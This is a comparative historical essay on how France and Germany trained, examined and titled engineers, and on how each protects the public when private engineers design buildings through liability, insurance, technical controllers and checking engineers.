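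In 1821 Beuth founded a separate school for industry in Berlin, the Gewerbe-Institut (trade institute), to teach future manufacturers and craftsmen. He later directed it and the building school at the same time, and many professors taught at both. Students of the building school walked fifteen minutes to the institute for physics, mathematics and statics. But only the building school prepared its students for the examination of state builders.

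### The Technische Hochschulen

In 1879 Prussia merged the Bauakademie with the successor to the Gewerbe-Institut to form the Technische Hochschule in Berlin, so future officials and industrial engineers now studied at the same institution. Technical colleges elsewhere in Germany were also growing and dividing engineering into more specialised subjects, each with its own professors and courses.

The colleges wanted the same standing as the universities, which trained lawyers, doctors and clergymen and alone could award doctorates. According to König, they pursued it by modelling engineering on physics and mathematics and making their teaching more theoretical. They won the right to award doctorates around 1900 and full legal equality with the universities around 1920.

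Industrialists complained that graduates of the colleges did not suit their needs. Towns, private individuals and industrialists therefore founded more practical schools below university level, and the states later did the same. Today's universities of applied sciences developed from these intermediate schools. Before the First World War, when Germany had more than 100,000 engineers, the intermediate schools produced about five engineers for every one from a Technische Hochschule.

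The Prussian state's 1906 rules required a degree from a Technische Hochschule for higher technical office, so even a capable engineer from an intermediate school could not qualify by passing the final examination. The type of school mattered much less in industry, where such engineers could do well because managers valued practical experience. Managers also helped defeat an attempt by some college graduates to reserve the title "engineer" for themselves.

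### Why lawyers ranked higher

German technical officials had lower standing than the French engineers of the Ponts and Mines corps. König writes that lawyers dominated the public service and that engineers felt discriminated against. But the 1906 rules gave a building trainee the same formal rank as a Referendar, the usual title of a law graduate in state training.

Where engineers had studied partly explains why they ranked below lawyers in government. McClelland argues that professions in Germany gained prestige from their ties to the universities and their closeness to state authority. In the early nineteenth century the universities declined to teach practical subjects, so governments put engineers in separate schools, often under the officials responsible for commerce. Officials tended to see the new professions as trades. The early technical schools also drilled their students and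 gave them much less freedom than university students had. By the time the technical colleges could award doctorates, lawyers had held the leading positions in government for generations.

Gispen (1990) argues in *New Profession, Old Order* that German society judged candidates for prestigious careers by the standards of the bureaucracy and of *Bildung*, the ideal of personal cultivation through learning. These standards put engineers at a disadvantage, however good their technical work, because what they offered was specialised, practical knowledge.

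Legal training also allowed graduates to become judges, administrators or private attorneys, whereas the building examination qualified engineers only for technical posts. This probably made lawyers easier to move between departments and so better suited to general leadership. Technical trainees had to learn the law of their own field, but this did not qualify them for the general administration.

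A general official could lead even a technical school. Beuth ran Prussia's main school for state builders from 1831 to 1845, though he had studied law and administration at Halle and had attended the Bauakademie for only half a year.

State employment also carried prestige, however. McClelland notes that private attorneys had the same legal qualifications as judges but were less respected and usually earned less. Similarly, a state engineer who ranked below the lawyers in his office may still have stood above an engineer in private practice. These explanations concern social standing, and showing how often a ministry chose a lawyer over an engineer for the same post would require personnel records.

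### The technical traineeship today

Germany still trains and examines engineers for public office. The rules for federal officials are in the Bundesministerium für Verkehr, Bau- und Wohnungswesen's *Verordnung über die Laufbahn, Ausbildung und Prüfung für den höheren technischen Verwaltungsdienst* (2004), an ordinance last amended in August 2021. It covers buildings, civil engineering, railways, mechanical and electrical engineering, and aviation.

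Applicants need a suitable university degree or an accredited master's degree from a university of applied sciences, so graduates of these second-tier colleges are no longer excluded from the higher service. If there are more than three qualified applicants per place, the authority can limit the selection process to the most promising. An independent commission of three officials, who take no instructions, then ranks the suitable applicants after written and oral tests. At least two of the officials should come from the higher technical service. This ranking resembles a French concours, but it comes after university and leads only to a traineeship.

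A successful applicant becomes a Baureferendar, or building trainee, and a civil servant whose appointment the authority can revoke. The traineeship lasts two years, though the authority can shorten it to 18 months. It is meant to prepare engineers for leading positions, so it includes law, administration, planning and economics as well as technical work. As in 1906, trainees keep a record that their supervisors check every month.

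The final test, now called the Große Staatsprüfung (great state examination), has kept the three parts of its Prussian predecessor:

| | Prussia, 1906 | Federal service, 2004 ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| Traineeship | At least 3 years; 2 years and 3 months for mechanical engineers | 2 years |
| Work at home | 4 months, or 6 months for buildings | 6 weeks |
| Supervised papers | 3 days | 4 papers of 6 hours each, on consecutive working days |
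| Oral examination | 2 days | 2 days, including a short talk |

At least one of the four supervised papers must deal with administration or law. The oral ends with a talk of five to ten minutes on a topic the trainee learns twenty minutes beforehand. The examiners are mostly officials of the higher technical service, though the wider boards that supply them can include professors and officials qualified as judges. The examiners are independent in their marking, and two of them mark the work done at home. A trainee can ask them to accept an entry for the Schinkel competition, which the Berlin association of architects and engineers runs, in place of that work.

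Trainees who pass the examination qualify for the federal higher technical service. A new official serves a probationary period before becoming a Baurat (building councillor), and can later be promoted to Leitender Baudirektor (senior building director) and beyond. As in Prussia, the qualification is for public office and gives the holder no exclusive right to design work.

The resemblance to 1906 fits Nägelke and Welzbacher's view that Prussia laid the foundations of the building administration between 1790 and 1810, and that officials adapted them to an industrial state between 1871 and 1895 in a form that still has effects today. But their evidence on recruitment ends in 1933, so it cannot show whether the service still recruits from a narrow group of families. The current rules at least give outsiders more routes into the higher technical service. Officials from lower grades can join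 after a selection process, either by taking the traineeship and examination with the other trainees or by completing a separate course of at least two years that combines classes with practical work.

Governments are still changing these routes. In its notice *Wechsel vom gehobenen in den höheren technischen Dienst*, VBB, a union of defence officials, welcomes new federal career rules that make it easier for strong performers to move up to the higher technical service from the grade below. The states have their own systems, and in August 2025 Bavaria amended its rules for technical officials in building and the environment, according to the state's law gazette, the Bayerisches Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt (2025).

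## Why did neither country license private engineers?

The examinations for the French corps and the German building service controlled entry to public office, but private firms could hire whom they liked. Engineers in those firms asked the state for protection too, around 1900 in Germany and after the First World War in France. They mainly wanted a protected title, which they eventually got. Neither state required a licence for engineering work in general, although German building law limits who may submit plans for some buildings.

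### The argument from bureaucracy

Lundgreen's *Engineering education in Europe and the U.S.A., 1750–1930* asks why schools came to dominate the training of engineers so much later in England and the United States than in France and Germany. The answer can be extended to licences as follows:

1. Continental governments needed trained engineers before private industry did, and set up schools to supply their own offices.
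2. State engineers combined academic training with public rank, so other engineers took them as the model of success.
3. Engineers in private firms wanted the same standing and imitated the public service.
4. They therefore wanted diplomas equal to those of state engineers, and had less reason to seek control over who could practise.

Lundgreen's own argument ends with the imitation of the public service. The claim about licences is an inference from it, and needs separate evidence.

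The dates fit the claim that state engineers came before private ones. The French corps and the Prussian building academy both existed before their countries had much industry, and most early graduates of the German technical schools went into public service. Atlan and Grelon (2009), in *L'identité d'ingénieur chahutée par les évolutions du capitalisme*, add that at the start of the nineteenth century only state engineers in France had a recognised title, which was a rank in the state service.

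In 1829, a businessman and three scientists founded the École centrale in Paris as a private school for industry. It gave its students an engineering diploma after three years, which Grelon believes was the first use of the term anywhere. He calls it a "hold-up" on the title, because someone with a diploma and no experience could now claim to be an engineer. The school's graduates needed several decades to persuade industry that the diploma had value.

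The diploma was not copied from the state engineers. *Le diplôme d'ingénieur* (Godelier 2020) points out that Polytechnique students bound for the corps hardly needed one, since the state recruited them directly. The École centrale's students did have to find employers, and industrialists sat on its council. Private engineers also defined themselves against the corps. At the public works school that Léon Eyrolles founded in 1891, students sought recognition as rivals of the Ponts engineers, who usually held the top posts in construction firms and placed the public orders. But these rivals still measured themselves against the corps, so Godelier's evidence fits Lundgreen's argument reasonably well.

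### The American comparison

The United States also had a state engineering school and corps. The military academy at West Point opened in 1802 and trained officers for the Army Corps of Engineers, which also worked on civil projects. American states still began to license engineers in 1907, so such institutions do not rule out licensure. Lundgreen's argument works only if the American corps did not set the standard for civilian engineers.

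Some evidence suggests that it did fail. In *German Engineers and American Social Theory*, Gispen (1988) notes that the first leaders of the profession in Britain and the United States were entrepreneurs with a practical, empirical outlook. American colleges also resisted technical subjects. According to a history from the National Academies, few important new technical courses appeared until 1845, when industrialists began to press for them.

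The later dates are harder to explain. The National Academies history counts 6 American engineering schools in 1862, 70 in 1872 and 85 in 1880, so by 1907 American engineers had been able to get degrees in large numbers for a generation. If a diploma were enough to satisfy them, demand for licences should have been weak by then.

A simpler reason may be that a government with enough engineers of its own has less need to vet the rest, whatever private engineers think about status. Wyoming passed its licensing law in response to maps from private people, whereas a French minister could give such work to the corps. This explanation fits the origin of American licensure well, but the evidence comes from one state and may not explain why all the others followed.

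### The French law of 1934

Grelon (2025), in *La reconnaissance des ingénieurs autodidactes par la loi*, traces the French law to the engineering schools' alumni associations and to engineers' unions, most of which were founded at the end of the First World War. These groups had long wanted a law, and the economic crisis made them press harder because they faced what they called unfair competition from businesses that awarded diplomas after a few months. Parliament passed the law unanimously in July 1934.

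This account involves no disaster. The unions complained about competition and worthless diplomas, and the law's seventeen articles contain nothing about public safety. A speaker in the parliamentary debates may have raised an accident, but the law contains no reference to one. The German dispute over the title was also about status. American licensure, too, began in response to bad maps rather than a disaster.

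Under the Ministère de l'Éducation nationale's *Loi sur les conditions de délivrance et usage du titre d'ingénieur diplômé* (1934), anyone who used the words "ingénieur diplômé" had to follow them immediately with a specific title that the state had created, recognised or registered. Misuse was an offence under the penal code. Anyone could still use the word "ingénieur" on its own and do engineering work.

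The law also created the Commission des titres d'ingénieur, which still accredits French engineering courses. The minister for technical education chose half its members from the staff of public universities and technical grandes écoles. The main employers' organisation and the engineers' technical and professional associations each named a quarter, so engineers' associations had no more seats than employers on the body that governed their title.

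The commission advised on all questions about the title, but its power to decide applied to private schools. An inspector reported on a school's teaching, and the commission then decided whether the teaching was good enough for an engineering diploma. The school could read the report, ask for a hearing and appeal within two months. The commission could withdraw the right to award the diploma only if it had issued a warning and an inspector found a year later that the warning had had no effect. An American board follows a similar procedure before it revokes an engineer's licence, but the French procedure applied only to schools.

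One transitional rule supports Lundgreen's argument. It automatically recognised a private school's titles if state engineers or student engineers were attending courses there when the law took effect. Parliament thus accepted their presence as proof of the school's quality.

For many years the title did not guarantee a uniform standard. The commission's first list had 90 schools, which many engineers thought too many. In the 1950s some schools still trained engineers in three years while others took four or five, counting preparatory classes, and the commission brought them all to five only after a long effort. It now gets 55% of its money from the schools it judges and 45% from the ministry, according to *CTI*, a profile by ENQA, the European association of higher-education quality agencies.

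### An examination for the self-taught

The law had to deal with the many people who already worked as engineers without a diploma. Grelon reports that, by one estimate from the time, France had about 60,000 working engineers, half of whom had no engineering title. Employers still gave them engineers' responsibilities.

Under Article 8, self-taught technicians, people who had attended lectures without enrolling for a diploma, and correspondence students could apply to take an examination after five years of practice in industry. The examination took place at the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers (CNAM), a state institution in Paris that taught evening classes to workers and managers. A decree of March 1935 set out the details, and CNAM held the first session in 1936.

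Candidates wrote a detailed account of their work as engineers and defended it before a jury. They then took a written paper in theory, oral examinations and practical tests in CNAM's laboratories. The École centrale helped to examine subjects that CNAM did not teach. This process tested engineering work more directly than the ordinary diploma did, since a graduate could obtain the diploma with no experience.

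SIDPE, the association of engineers who hold this state diploma, attributes article 8 to a shortage of graduates, many of whom had died in the First World War and had to be replaced in industry. This is hard to reconcile with the unions' complaints about competition during a slump, although a country can lack graduates and jobs at the same time. The size of the untitled group is probably a better explanation, since a law that offered nothing to half the country's engineers would have antagonised them and their employers.

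Most engineers without a title never took the examination. SIDPE counts just over 4,000 holders of the diploma. Even if all of them had been working in 1934, they would have made up only about one in seven of the estimated 30,000 engineers without a title. The others could keep working because the law did not affect their right to do so.

The route still exists in a different form. According to Clermont Auvergne INP's *Comment devenir ingénieur diplômé par l'État*, a guide for candidates, applicants still need five years' experience. After an interview about their work, they have about six months to write a dissertation on a project. They then defend the dissertation before a jury at an engineering school, and a national jury makes the final decision.

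Engineers continued to defend this kind of exception. In October 1937 the journal Le Génie civil (1937) printed resolutions in which an engineers' congress asked that any new rules limiting engineers' professional activity include a similar route for the self-taught. The delegates evidently thought such limits might come and wanted to soften them. Belgium had a similar argument at about the same time. In the 1931–32 session, its government proposed to turn "ingénieur" from an everyday job description into a purely academic title, and a committee of the Chambre des représentants received many complaints from people who feared losing a position they already held.

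### The German dispute over a title

German engineers disagreed about who belonged to the profession. König describes four groups around 1900: graduates of the Technische Hochschulen, graduates of the intermediate schools, engineers who had trained in workshops, and technicians, whom the others eventually excluded. Workshop-trained engineers had been the majority until the 1880s, but their share then fell quickly.

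After 1900 an influential group of college graduates tried to reserve the word "engineer" for themselves. Graduates of the intermediate schools would have had to call themselves technicians. Industrialists and managers opposed this because they did not want to lower the standing of people they relied on. The college graduates also could not count on the main engineering association, the Verein Deutscher Ingenieure (Association of German Engineers), because they were a minority in it and most supporters of the intermediate schools were members.

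Legal protection came half a century later and took a different form. East Germany acted first. Its 1962 ordinance, the *Verordnung über die Führung der Berufsbezeichnung „Ingenieur“*, published in the Gesetzblatt der DDR, set out who could use the title of engineer. West Germany followed in the mid-1960s, according to the engineers' magazine Deutsches Ingenieurblatt. But on 25 June 1969 the federal constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, held that the federal parliament had no power to pass such a law.

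The German states then passed their own laws protecting the title. North Rhine-Westphalia's *Gesetz zum Schutze der Berufsbezeichnung „Ingenieur/Ingenieurin“* (1970) reserves the word "Ingenieur", alone or in a longer title. Under the current version, people can use it if they have studied a technical or scientific subject for at least three years at a German institution of higher education, or if they graduated from a public engineering school or a private one with equivalent status.

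The German laws protect more than the French one, because a German without the right education cannot use even the word "engineer" alone as a title. But they gave the title to graduates of both kinds of school, which the college graduates of 1900 had tried to prevent. König regards the state laws as the end of the workshop-trained engineer, since they made school compulsory for the title, though by then very few such engineers were left to object.

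### Why architects got more

France did reserve some building work for architects. Proposals to regulate the profession appeared from 1930, especially under the left-wing Popular Front government later in the decade. Most came from an association of architects with government diplomas, according to the Ordre des architectes (2015), the architects' professional body. The Vichy regime created the Ordre and protected the title of architect in a law of 31 December 1940. An ordinance of October 1945 confirmed it after the Liberation.

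Clients did not have to employ an architect until the law of 3 January 1977. Under article 3, in the version that the Ordre des architectes (1977) publishes, anyone applying for a building permit must use an architect for the architectural design in the application. Other specialists may still take part in the design. Individuals and farms that build for themselves below a certain floor area are exempt.

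An earlier government bill, before the Sénat in the 1972–73 session, had used the same approach. The government argued that architects' long training and experience justified presuming that their buildings would be good. The bill made using an architect compulsory but let other specialists share the design, to avoid giving architects a monopoly.

The French state created a professional body with reserved work for architects, and a democratic parliament later strengthened it. This weakens the explanation that engineers had no licence because the state objected to such bodies in principle. The architects who campaigned for regulation already had government diplomas, and their association's name even referred to them, so the case also weakens the explanation that a state-backed diploma makes a licence unnecessary.

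A ministerial answer from the Assemblée nationale quotes the grounds for the 1977 rule as architectural creation, the quality of buildings, their fit with their surroundings, and respect for landscapes and heritage. "Quality" may include structural soundness, but most of the list concerns appearance and setting. The law therefore requires an approved person to design the building's form, but not to calculate whether it will stand up.

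A likely reason for the difference is how each group earned its living. Architects typically worked for clients who knew little about building and might hire an architect only once, while most engineers worked for firms that could observe them for years. In 2008, 89% of French graduate engineers held managerial or professional staff posts (*cadres*), and only 4% had some other professional activity. An employer can promote or dismiss an engineer based on past work, so it has less need for a public board's opinion. But people outside the firm, such as drivers who use its bridges, still have no way to judge whether its engineers are competent.

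Official documents can blur the difference between a title and a right to practise. The Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec's *Refonte administrative de l'arrangement en vue de la reconnaissance mutuelle des qualifications* (2020) treats engineering as a regulated profession in both France and Québec, even though only Québec restricts who may do the work. The French title also covers several applied sciences that Québec does not count as engineering, so an annex to the agreement lists the French diplomas that qualify.

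| Law | What it reserves | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1934 | The words "ingénieur diplômé" | Graduates of approved schools and people who pass the state examination |
| France, 1940 | The title of architect | Members of the Ordre des architectes |
| North Rhine-Westphalia, 1970 | The word "Ingenieur", alone or in a longer title | Graduates of technical or scientific courses |
| France, 1977 | The architectural design in an application for a building permit, with exceptions | Registered architects |
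| Québec, current rules | The title of engineer and the practice of engineering | Engineers with a permit from the Ordre des ingénieurs |

### Employers and divided engineers

Employers had good reasons to oppose a licence, which would have stopped them from promoting a capable technician to an engineer's job and given an outside body a say in whom they hired. German industrialists fought even the narrow use of a title. In France, employers gained a quarter of the seats on the commission and kept the freedom to call anyone an engineer.

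Daniel Atlan, later a human resources director at the steel company ArcelorMittal, experienced both sides of this freedom, with no public authority involved in either case. As a young science graduate he asked about work at a steelworks in Pompey, in Lorraine, and a colleague there told him he would never work in steel because he was not an engineer. In 1988 the steelmaker Usinor hired him under a contract that called him a "chief principal engineer", a grade meant, under the industry's collective agreement, for someone in charge of eight blast furnaces.

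But a licensing law with exemptions like Wyoming's need not affect employers much. French and German employers could have accepted a licence for independent consultants with similar exemptions. Their resistance explains why engineers employed in industry stayed unlicensed, but it explains less well why consultants did.

Engineers were also badly placed to campaign for a licence. German engineers disagreed about who was an engineer, and König finds that they took very little part in party politics before 1933. Grelon argues that French engineers felt more loyal to their schools than to the profession. A graduate of a famous grande école had little to gain from a licence that gave him the same standing as a graduate of a small regional school. This may be why the alumni associations supported a law that placed the school's name after the title.

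On balance, Lundgreen's argument best explains why private engineers cared so much about diplomas, and employers' opposition best explains why the law protected only a title. The example of the architects suggests that engineers might have won reserved work if more of them had sold their services directly to the public.

State control of education was probably another reason. König notes that the German state ran nearly all engineering education, so a German diploma already carried official approval. But the Deutsches Ingenieurblatt reports that the state no longer approves the content of engineering courses since the European degree reforms known as the Bologna process. Universities now award bachelor's and master's degrees under one set of laws, while separate engineering laws govern the title of engineer.

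*Die Ingenieure*, a paper from the Bavarian chamber of building engineers (Bayerische Ingenieurekammer-Bau), says legislators made a serious mistake by introducing the new degrees without new requirements for what a person with the title must have studied. One of its four main topics is engineers' right to practise in fields that affect safety. The chamber has an interest in stronger rights for its members, but its complaint is what one would expect if Germany had been relying on state-approved courses to serve some of the purposes of a licence. Bavaria's current law, the *Bayerisches Gesetz zum Schutz der Berufsbezeichnung Ingenieurin und Ingenieur* (2016), is still by name a law to protect a title.

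## What protects the public when a private engineer designs the work?

France and Germany did not license private engineers, so most of their safeguards apply to the work. France makes builders pay for serious defects and requires them to insure against the cost. Germany relies more on a second engineer to check the structural calculations. Both countries leave much of this checking to private inspectors, as Prussia did with steam boilers in the nineteenth century.

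### Ten years of liability

Under Article 1792 of the Code civil, the builder of a work is liable to the client, and to anyone who later buys it, for damage that threatens its solidity or makes it unfit for its purpose. The builder is liable even if the damage results from a defect in the ground. The owner does not have to prove negligence, and the builder can avoid liability only by proving that the damage had an outside cause. The liability lasts ten years from when the client accepts the work. The present wording comes from the Spinetta law of 4 January 1978, but the ten-year period dates from the Code civil of 1804.

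"Builder" here includes architects, contractors, technicians and anyone else with a contract to do work for the client, as well as people who sell a building they have had built (Bernardin-Ezran, 2026, *Le contrôle technique des constructions*). A consulting engineer hired by the client is therefore liable, with or without an engineering diploma. An engineer on the contractor's staff has no contract with the client, so the contractor is liable for that engineer's mistakes.

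Besides the ten-year guarantee in articles 1792, 1792-2 and 1792-4, the Code contains two shorter ones. *L'assurance de responsabilité civile décennale*, a 2022 brochure from the construction insurer SMABTP, lists a one-year guarantee of full completion (article 1792-6) and a two-year guarantee that equipment works properly (article 1792-3).

Liability does little to protect a client if the builder has gone bankrupt by the time cracks appear, so the Spinetta law made insurance compulsory for both builders and clients. Builders must insure their ten-year liability and be able to prove it, or face criminal penalties, according to *La garantie décennale* (2020), a guide by the law firm bjavocat. The client must take out a separate policy, the *assurance dommages-ouvrage* (damage insurance), before work starts. *Assurance dommages ouvrage* (2019), a factsheet from the consumer association UFC-Que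 Choisir, describes a two-stage system in which the client's policy pays for the repair before the question of fault is settled.

### From the first crack to the payment

If cracks open in a load-bearing wall of a block of flats four years after handover, the owners must first report the damage to the damage insurer in writing, by registered letter or with a receipt. bjavocat's *Assure toi et la garantie dommages ouvrage préfinancera* (2021) explains that regulations set what the report must contain and that courts reject any action against the insurer if the owners skipped this step. Asking a court to appoint an expert does not count as reporting the damage. If the cracks appear in the first year, the owners must also give the contractor formal notice to repair them, and can turn to the insurer only if the contractor fails to do so.

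An expert then examines the building. Under article L.242-1 of the Insurance Code, which the website French Business Law reproduces, the insurer has 60 days from receiving the claim to decide whether the policy covers the damage. If it does, the insurer has 90 days from the same date to make an offer that will pay for the repairs, although the first offer can be provisional.

An insurer that misses the 60-day deadline for answering a claim can lose most of its defences. In a ruling of January 2007, summarised in Cour d'appel's *Assurance dommages-ouvrage* (2018), the court held that a silent insurer, once notified by the owner, had to pay the full cost of restoring the building and could not rely on the limits in its contract. Ajaccio (2021), in *L'obligation de prise de position dans le délai de 60 jours*, reports a similarly strict ruling from the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil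 court, that an insurer must answer every claim within 60 days, even if it believes the owner has already reported the same defects.

The owners can now repair the wall. The insurer can then recover the money from the engineer, the contractor and their liability insurers, who may spend years disputing how much each owes.

According to French Business Law, the same article exempts public bodies from buying damage insurance, along with large companies that build for purposes other than housing. Private individuals who build a house must buy it, but the authorities have limited means of enforcing this. A ministerial answer from the Assemblée nationale points to a check by banks instead. The contract for a single house must include the damage policy's reference, and the lender verifies that it does.

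A French town that hires a private consultancy to design a road bridge has less protection than a family buying a flat. The town can claim against the designer and the contractor for ten years, but it is not required to take out damage insurance, and the 1978 law's insurance obligations concern building work. A driver injured on the bridge would have to sue under other rules, because article 1792 protects only the client and later buyers.

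### What insurers and controllers can ask for beforehand

The same 1978 law regulates the *contrôleur technique* (technical controller), an approved inspector who reviews the design and visits the site on the client's behalf. The current rules are in articles L.125-1 to L.125-5 and R.125-17 to R.125-19 of the Construction and Housing Code. Bernardin-Ezran, who works for the control firm Bureau Veritas Construction, lists the main cases in which a client must have a controller:

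- buildings open to the public, except those in the smallest category
- buildings whose top floor is more than 28 metres above the ground
- non-industrial buildings with difficult structures, such as cantilevers of more than 20 metres, basements deeper than 15 metres or foundations deeper than 30 metres
- certain buildings in earthquake and cyclone zones
- wind turbines more than 12 metres high

Separate rules add ski lifts, stands in sports grounds and slurry pits to the list. Road bridges are not on it, but the ministry also approves controllers for civil engineering works, so a town can choose to hire one for a bridge.

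Agence Qualité Construction's client guide *L'intervention du contrôleur technique* (2022) notes that the damage insurer may ask for technical control even where the law does not require it. A client who needs the policy then has little choice but to agree. The insurer has an interest in the result because it will be the first to pay if the building cracks.

Controllers first analyse what could go wrong, based on the difficulty of the project, the firms involved and statistics on past claims. They use this analysis to choose what to check, rather than checking everything. They can ask for a better soil survey, exact dimensions of the structure, or tests of a product that falls outside recognised standards. For each item they check, they give a favourable or unfavourable opinion, or suspend their opinion until they have more information. In one of the guide's examples, the controller finds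 that a reinforced concrete floor cannot meet the requirements for strength, fire resistance and summer comfort at the same time.

A controller cannot stop the work, because the opinion goes to the client, who decides whether to act on it. But ignoring it is risky. The fire safety commission that visits buildings open to the public may refuse its own approval over the same problem. If the building later fails, the controller's reports will show that the client and the builders knew of the danger. The final report also lists the opinions nobody acted on.

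The ministry approves controllers for a limited period and field, based on their competence, impartiality and independence. They may not design or build anything, or act as experts on building disputes. The law treats them as builders, so they share the ten-year liability for what they were hired to check. This liability gives them a strong reason to report problems, although the client still chooses and pays them. Agence Qualité Construction advises clients to be wary of a controller who offers too few hours or too low a daily rate, which suggests that price competition can reduce the quality of the checks.

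Bernardin-Ezran stresses that controllers have a duty to take proper care but do not guarantee the result. They make spot checks and rely on the contractors' own inspections for the rest. Courts may expect more. A report on technical control from IGEDD, the environment ministry's inspectorate, has sections on the growing share of liability that falls on controllers, courts' systematic use of joint liability, and the resulting rise in insurance premiums. Under joint liability, a well-insured controller can end up paying for a contractor who has no insurance.

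Regional and local offices of the ministry still inspect some completed buildings, but they do so to police compliance with the construction rules. A state report on Vie publique, the government's information site, distinguishes this aim from that of technical control and treats wider compulsory technical control as a question worth studying.

### Who may submit plans in Germany

In Germany, building law belongs to the states. In Bavaria, for example, the owner must submit plans prepared by someone entitled to do so to the building authority, unless the project is small enough to be exempt from any official procedure. Article 61 of the Bavarian building code (BayBO), *Bauvorlageberechtigung*, gives the general right to prepare these plans to architects and to engineers on a list kept by the Bavarian chamber of building engineers. To join the list, an engineer must show a degree in civil engineering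 or building construction and at least two years' practice in designing buildings. Bavaria also accepts comparable listings from other states.

There are many exceptions. Other graduates in architecture and civil engineering, state-examined building technicians, and master masons and carpenters can submit plans for houses with up to three flats, farm buildings, small garages and single-storey commercial buildings of up to 250 square metres. A company can submit plans if someone entitled to do so directs the work and is named on the plans. Officials qualified for a technical building post at pay grade A 10 or above can submit plans for their employer without joining the list. For these officials, Bavaria relies on its own training and examinations, much as Wyoming exempts federal engineers from its licence.

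Each of the sixteen German states has a chamber of engineers, a public body created by state law. The chambers had about 43,000 members, most of them voluntary, according to *Professional Qualifications in German Engineer Chambers*, which their federal organisation, the Bundesingenieurkammer, last updated in 2012. Membership was compulsory for about 15,000 consulting engineers, who have their own protected title and must be independent, have at least three years' practice and carry insurance. In eight states, engineers who wanted to submit building plans had to join a chamber, while in the others they only had to be on a list. No state required either group to pass a professional examination.

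This amounts to a partial licence, because it reserves certain work as well as a title, and a public body keeps the list of people who may do that work. But it is much narrower than an American licence. An engineer who designs machines or factory equipment doesn't have to be listed, and even for buildings the chamber looks at an applicant's degree and period of practice without testing what they learned.

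The European Commission has also treated these rules as a matter of access to a profession. It brought infringement proceedings against Germany over them, arguing that Germany had not properly implemented the directive on recognising professional qualifications. *Änderung der Musterbauordnung* (2022), a paper for the conference of state building ministers (Bauministerkonferenz), reports that the case began with the states' model building code and the code of North Rhine-Westphalia, then spread to other states. The ministers agreed changes to the model code in September 2022. In a letter of March 2023, the federal chambers of engineers and architects urged the states not to adopt some of these changes and opposed any wider right for craftsmen to submit plans (Bundesingenieurkammer und Bundesarchitektenkammer 2023). The chambers' members include the people who already hold the full right to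 submit plans, so the chambers have an interest in limiting who else gets it.

### The Prüfingenieur

Bavaria has separate rules for structural calculations, which depend on the building's class, from 1 to 5, with the largest buildings in class 5. For classes 1 to 3, BayBO's *Art. 62a Standsicherheitsnachweis* requires whoever prepares the calculations to have a relevant degree and three years' experience in structural design, with some exceptions for technicians and master craftsmen. These calculations generally aren't checked by anyone else. For classes 4 and 5, where a failure would do the most harm, the article sets no such condition but requires an approved engineer to certify the calculations.

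Many structures get no check. Houses in classes 1 and 2 are exempt, and so are single-storey buildings that people use only briefly or not at all, if they have an area of up to 1,600 square metres and spans of up to 12 metres. Bridges, tanks, retaining walls and stands need a certificate only if they meet separate criteria.

Two kinds of approved engineer do the checking. A *Prüfingenieur* (checking engineer) works for the building authority and exercises public power on its behalf. A *Prüfsachverständiger* (checking expert) works for the client, who commissions the certificate but cannot give the expert instructions. When a special building in Bavaria needs a check, only the authority itself, a state checking office or a Prüfingenieur may do it. Both roles require the same qualifications, and a Prüfingenieur for structural stability can normally act in either.

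The role has Prussian roots. The Prussian state archives (Geheimes Staatsarchiv Preußischer Kulturbesitz) hold a finance ministry file from 1926 to 1930 on setting up offices to check structural calculations (*Errichtung von Prüfungsstellen für statische Berechnungen*) and a 1932 budget return from a state checking office in Berlin. Individual Prüfingenieure had their own committee by 1939, the first year covered by the archives' file *Ausschuß für Prüfingenieure für Statik. Sitzungen*.

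Today's entry requirements for checking engineers are stricter than those for an ordinary American licence. The *Verordnung über die Prüfingenieure, Prüfämter und Prüfsachverständigen im Bauwesen* (Bayerisches Staatsministerium des Innern, 2007) requires a civil engineering degree and ten years' experience, including at least five preparing structural calculations and at least one managing construction. The candidate must have worked independently or as a full-time professor for the last two years. A board of at least six people then decides whether the candidate has above-average ability and the necessary knowledge. It includes professors, a practising engineer or someone from the building industry, an official, and a member proposed by the checking engineers' association. The board can set written and oral examinations, which a candidate can repeat only twice, counting attempts in other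 states.

The ordinance also tries to keep the checkers independent. They may have no interest in making, selling or supplying anything connected with their work. They must refuse a job if they, their staff or their partners have already worked on the project. They may use assistants only as far as they can fully supervise them, and must take on no more projects than they can also follow on site. The state approves individual engineers, whereas France can approve a whole company. A Bavarian circular, the *28. Rundschreiben* (2025), confirms that even in a partnership the commission goes to the individual engineer.

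The authority can withdraw a Prüfingenieur's approval for serious, repeated or grossly negligent breaches of duty, and the approval ends at age 70 in any case. The approval is in effect a licence to check designs, though the engineer who made the design may hold no licence.

Unlike French controllers, German checkers may also design buildings, as long as they do not check their own. Hennecke (2021), in *Vier-Augen-Prinzip erhöht die Sicherheit am Bau*, argues that designing keeps checkers in touch with practice. This is plausible, but allowing checkers to design also means that an engineer may check the work of a competitor, or of a firm that will later check theirs. Hennecke, vice-president of the checking engineers' federal association, admits that builders often regard checkers as an obstacle.

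*Structural Safety and Failure Case Studies in Germany* (2022), whose lead author is also a checking engineer, argues that independent review is often the last chance to catch a small slip or a serious misjudgement, because design work is now split among many firms that use complex software under time pressure. *Qualifications and Internal Checks versus Independent Proof of Structural Design* (2017) describes an intense debate among engineers elsewhere in Europe over whether self-regulation and a firm's internal checks could replace independent ones.

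### How Prussia handed over its boilers

Prussia at first relied on its own officials to protect workers from deadly steam boiler accidents. They issued formulas in 1831 and 1838 for the required thickness of boiler walls, and technical civil servants supervised the engines. Lundgreen (1980), in *German technical associations between science, industry, and the state, 1860-1914*, explains how the officials lost responsibility for both writing the rules and carrying out inspections.

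The Verein Deutscher Ingenieure, founded in 1856, and the ironworks engineers' association, founded in 1860, attacked the government's boiler formulas as petty and inefficient. In response, the government first stopped regulating how manufacturers built boilers and limited its supervision to a pressure test of the finished product. Such a test shows that a boiler holds pressure on the day it is tested, but it may not reveal poor material that will weaken with use.

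Boilers kept exploding, and the engineers had to reconsider. They returned to detailed rules of the kind they had attacked, but now wrote the rules themselves. Their associations set up a committee that included boiler makers, metal producers and plate manufacturers. It produced the Würzburg norms of 1881, for testing boiler materials, and the Hamburg norms of 1885, which contained conditions and formulas for the strength of the plates.

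Boiler inspection moved out of the civil service over the same decades. Boiler owners had begun to form voluntary supervisory associations, which they financed themselves and which employed their own engineers. In 1872 Prussia accepted these engineers as an alternative to its civil servants. The associations gradually took on more of the work, and in 1900 the state ended the dual system and required anyone who needed a boiler inspected to use an association.

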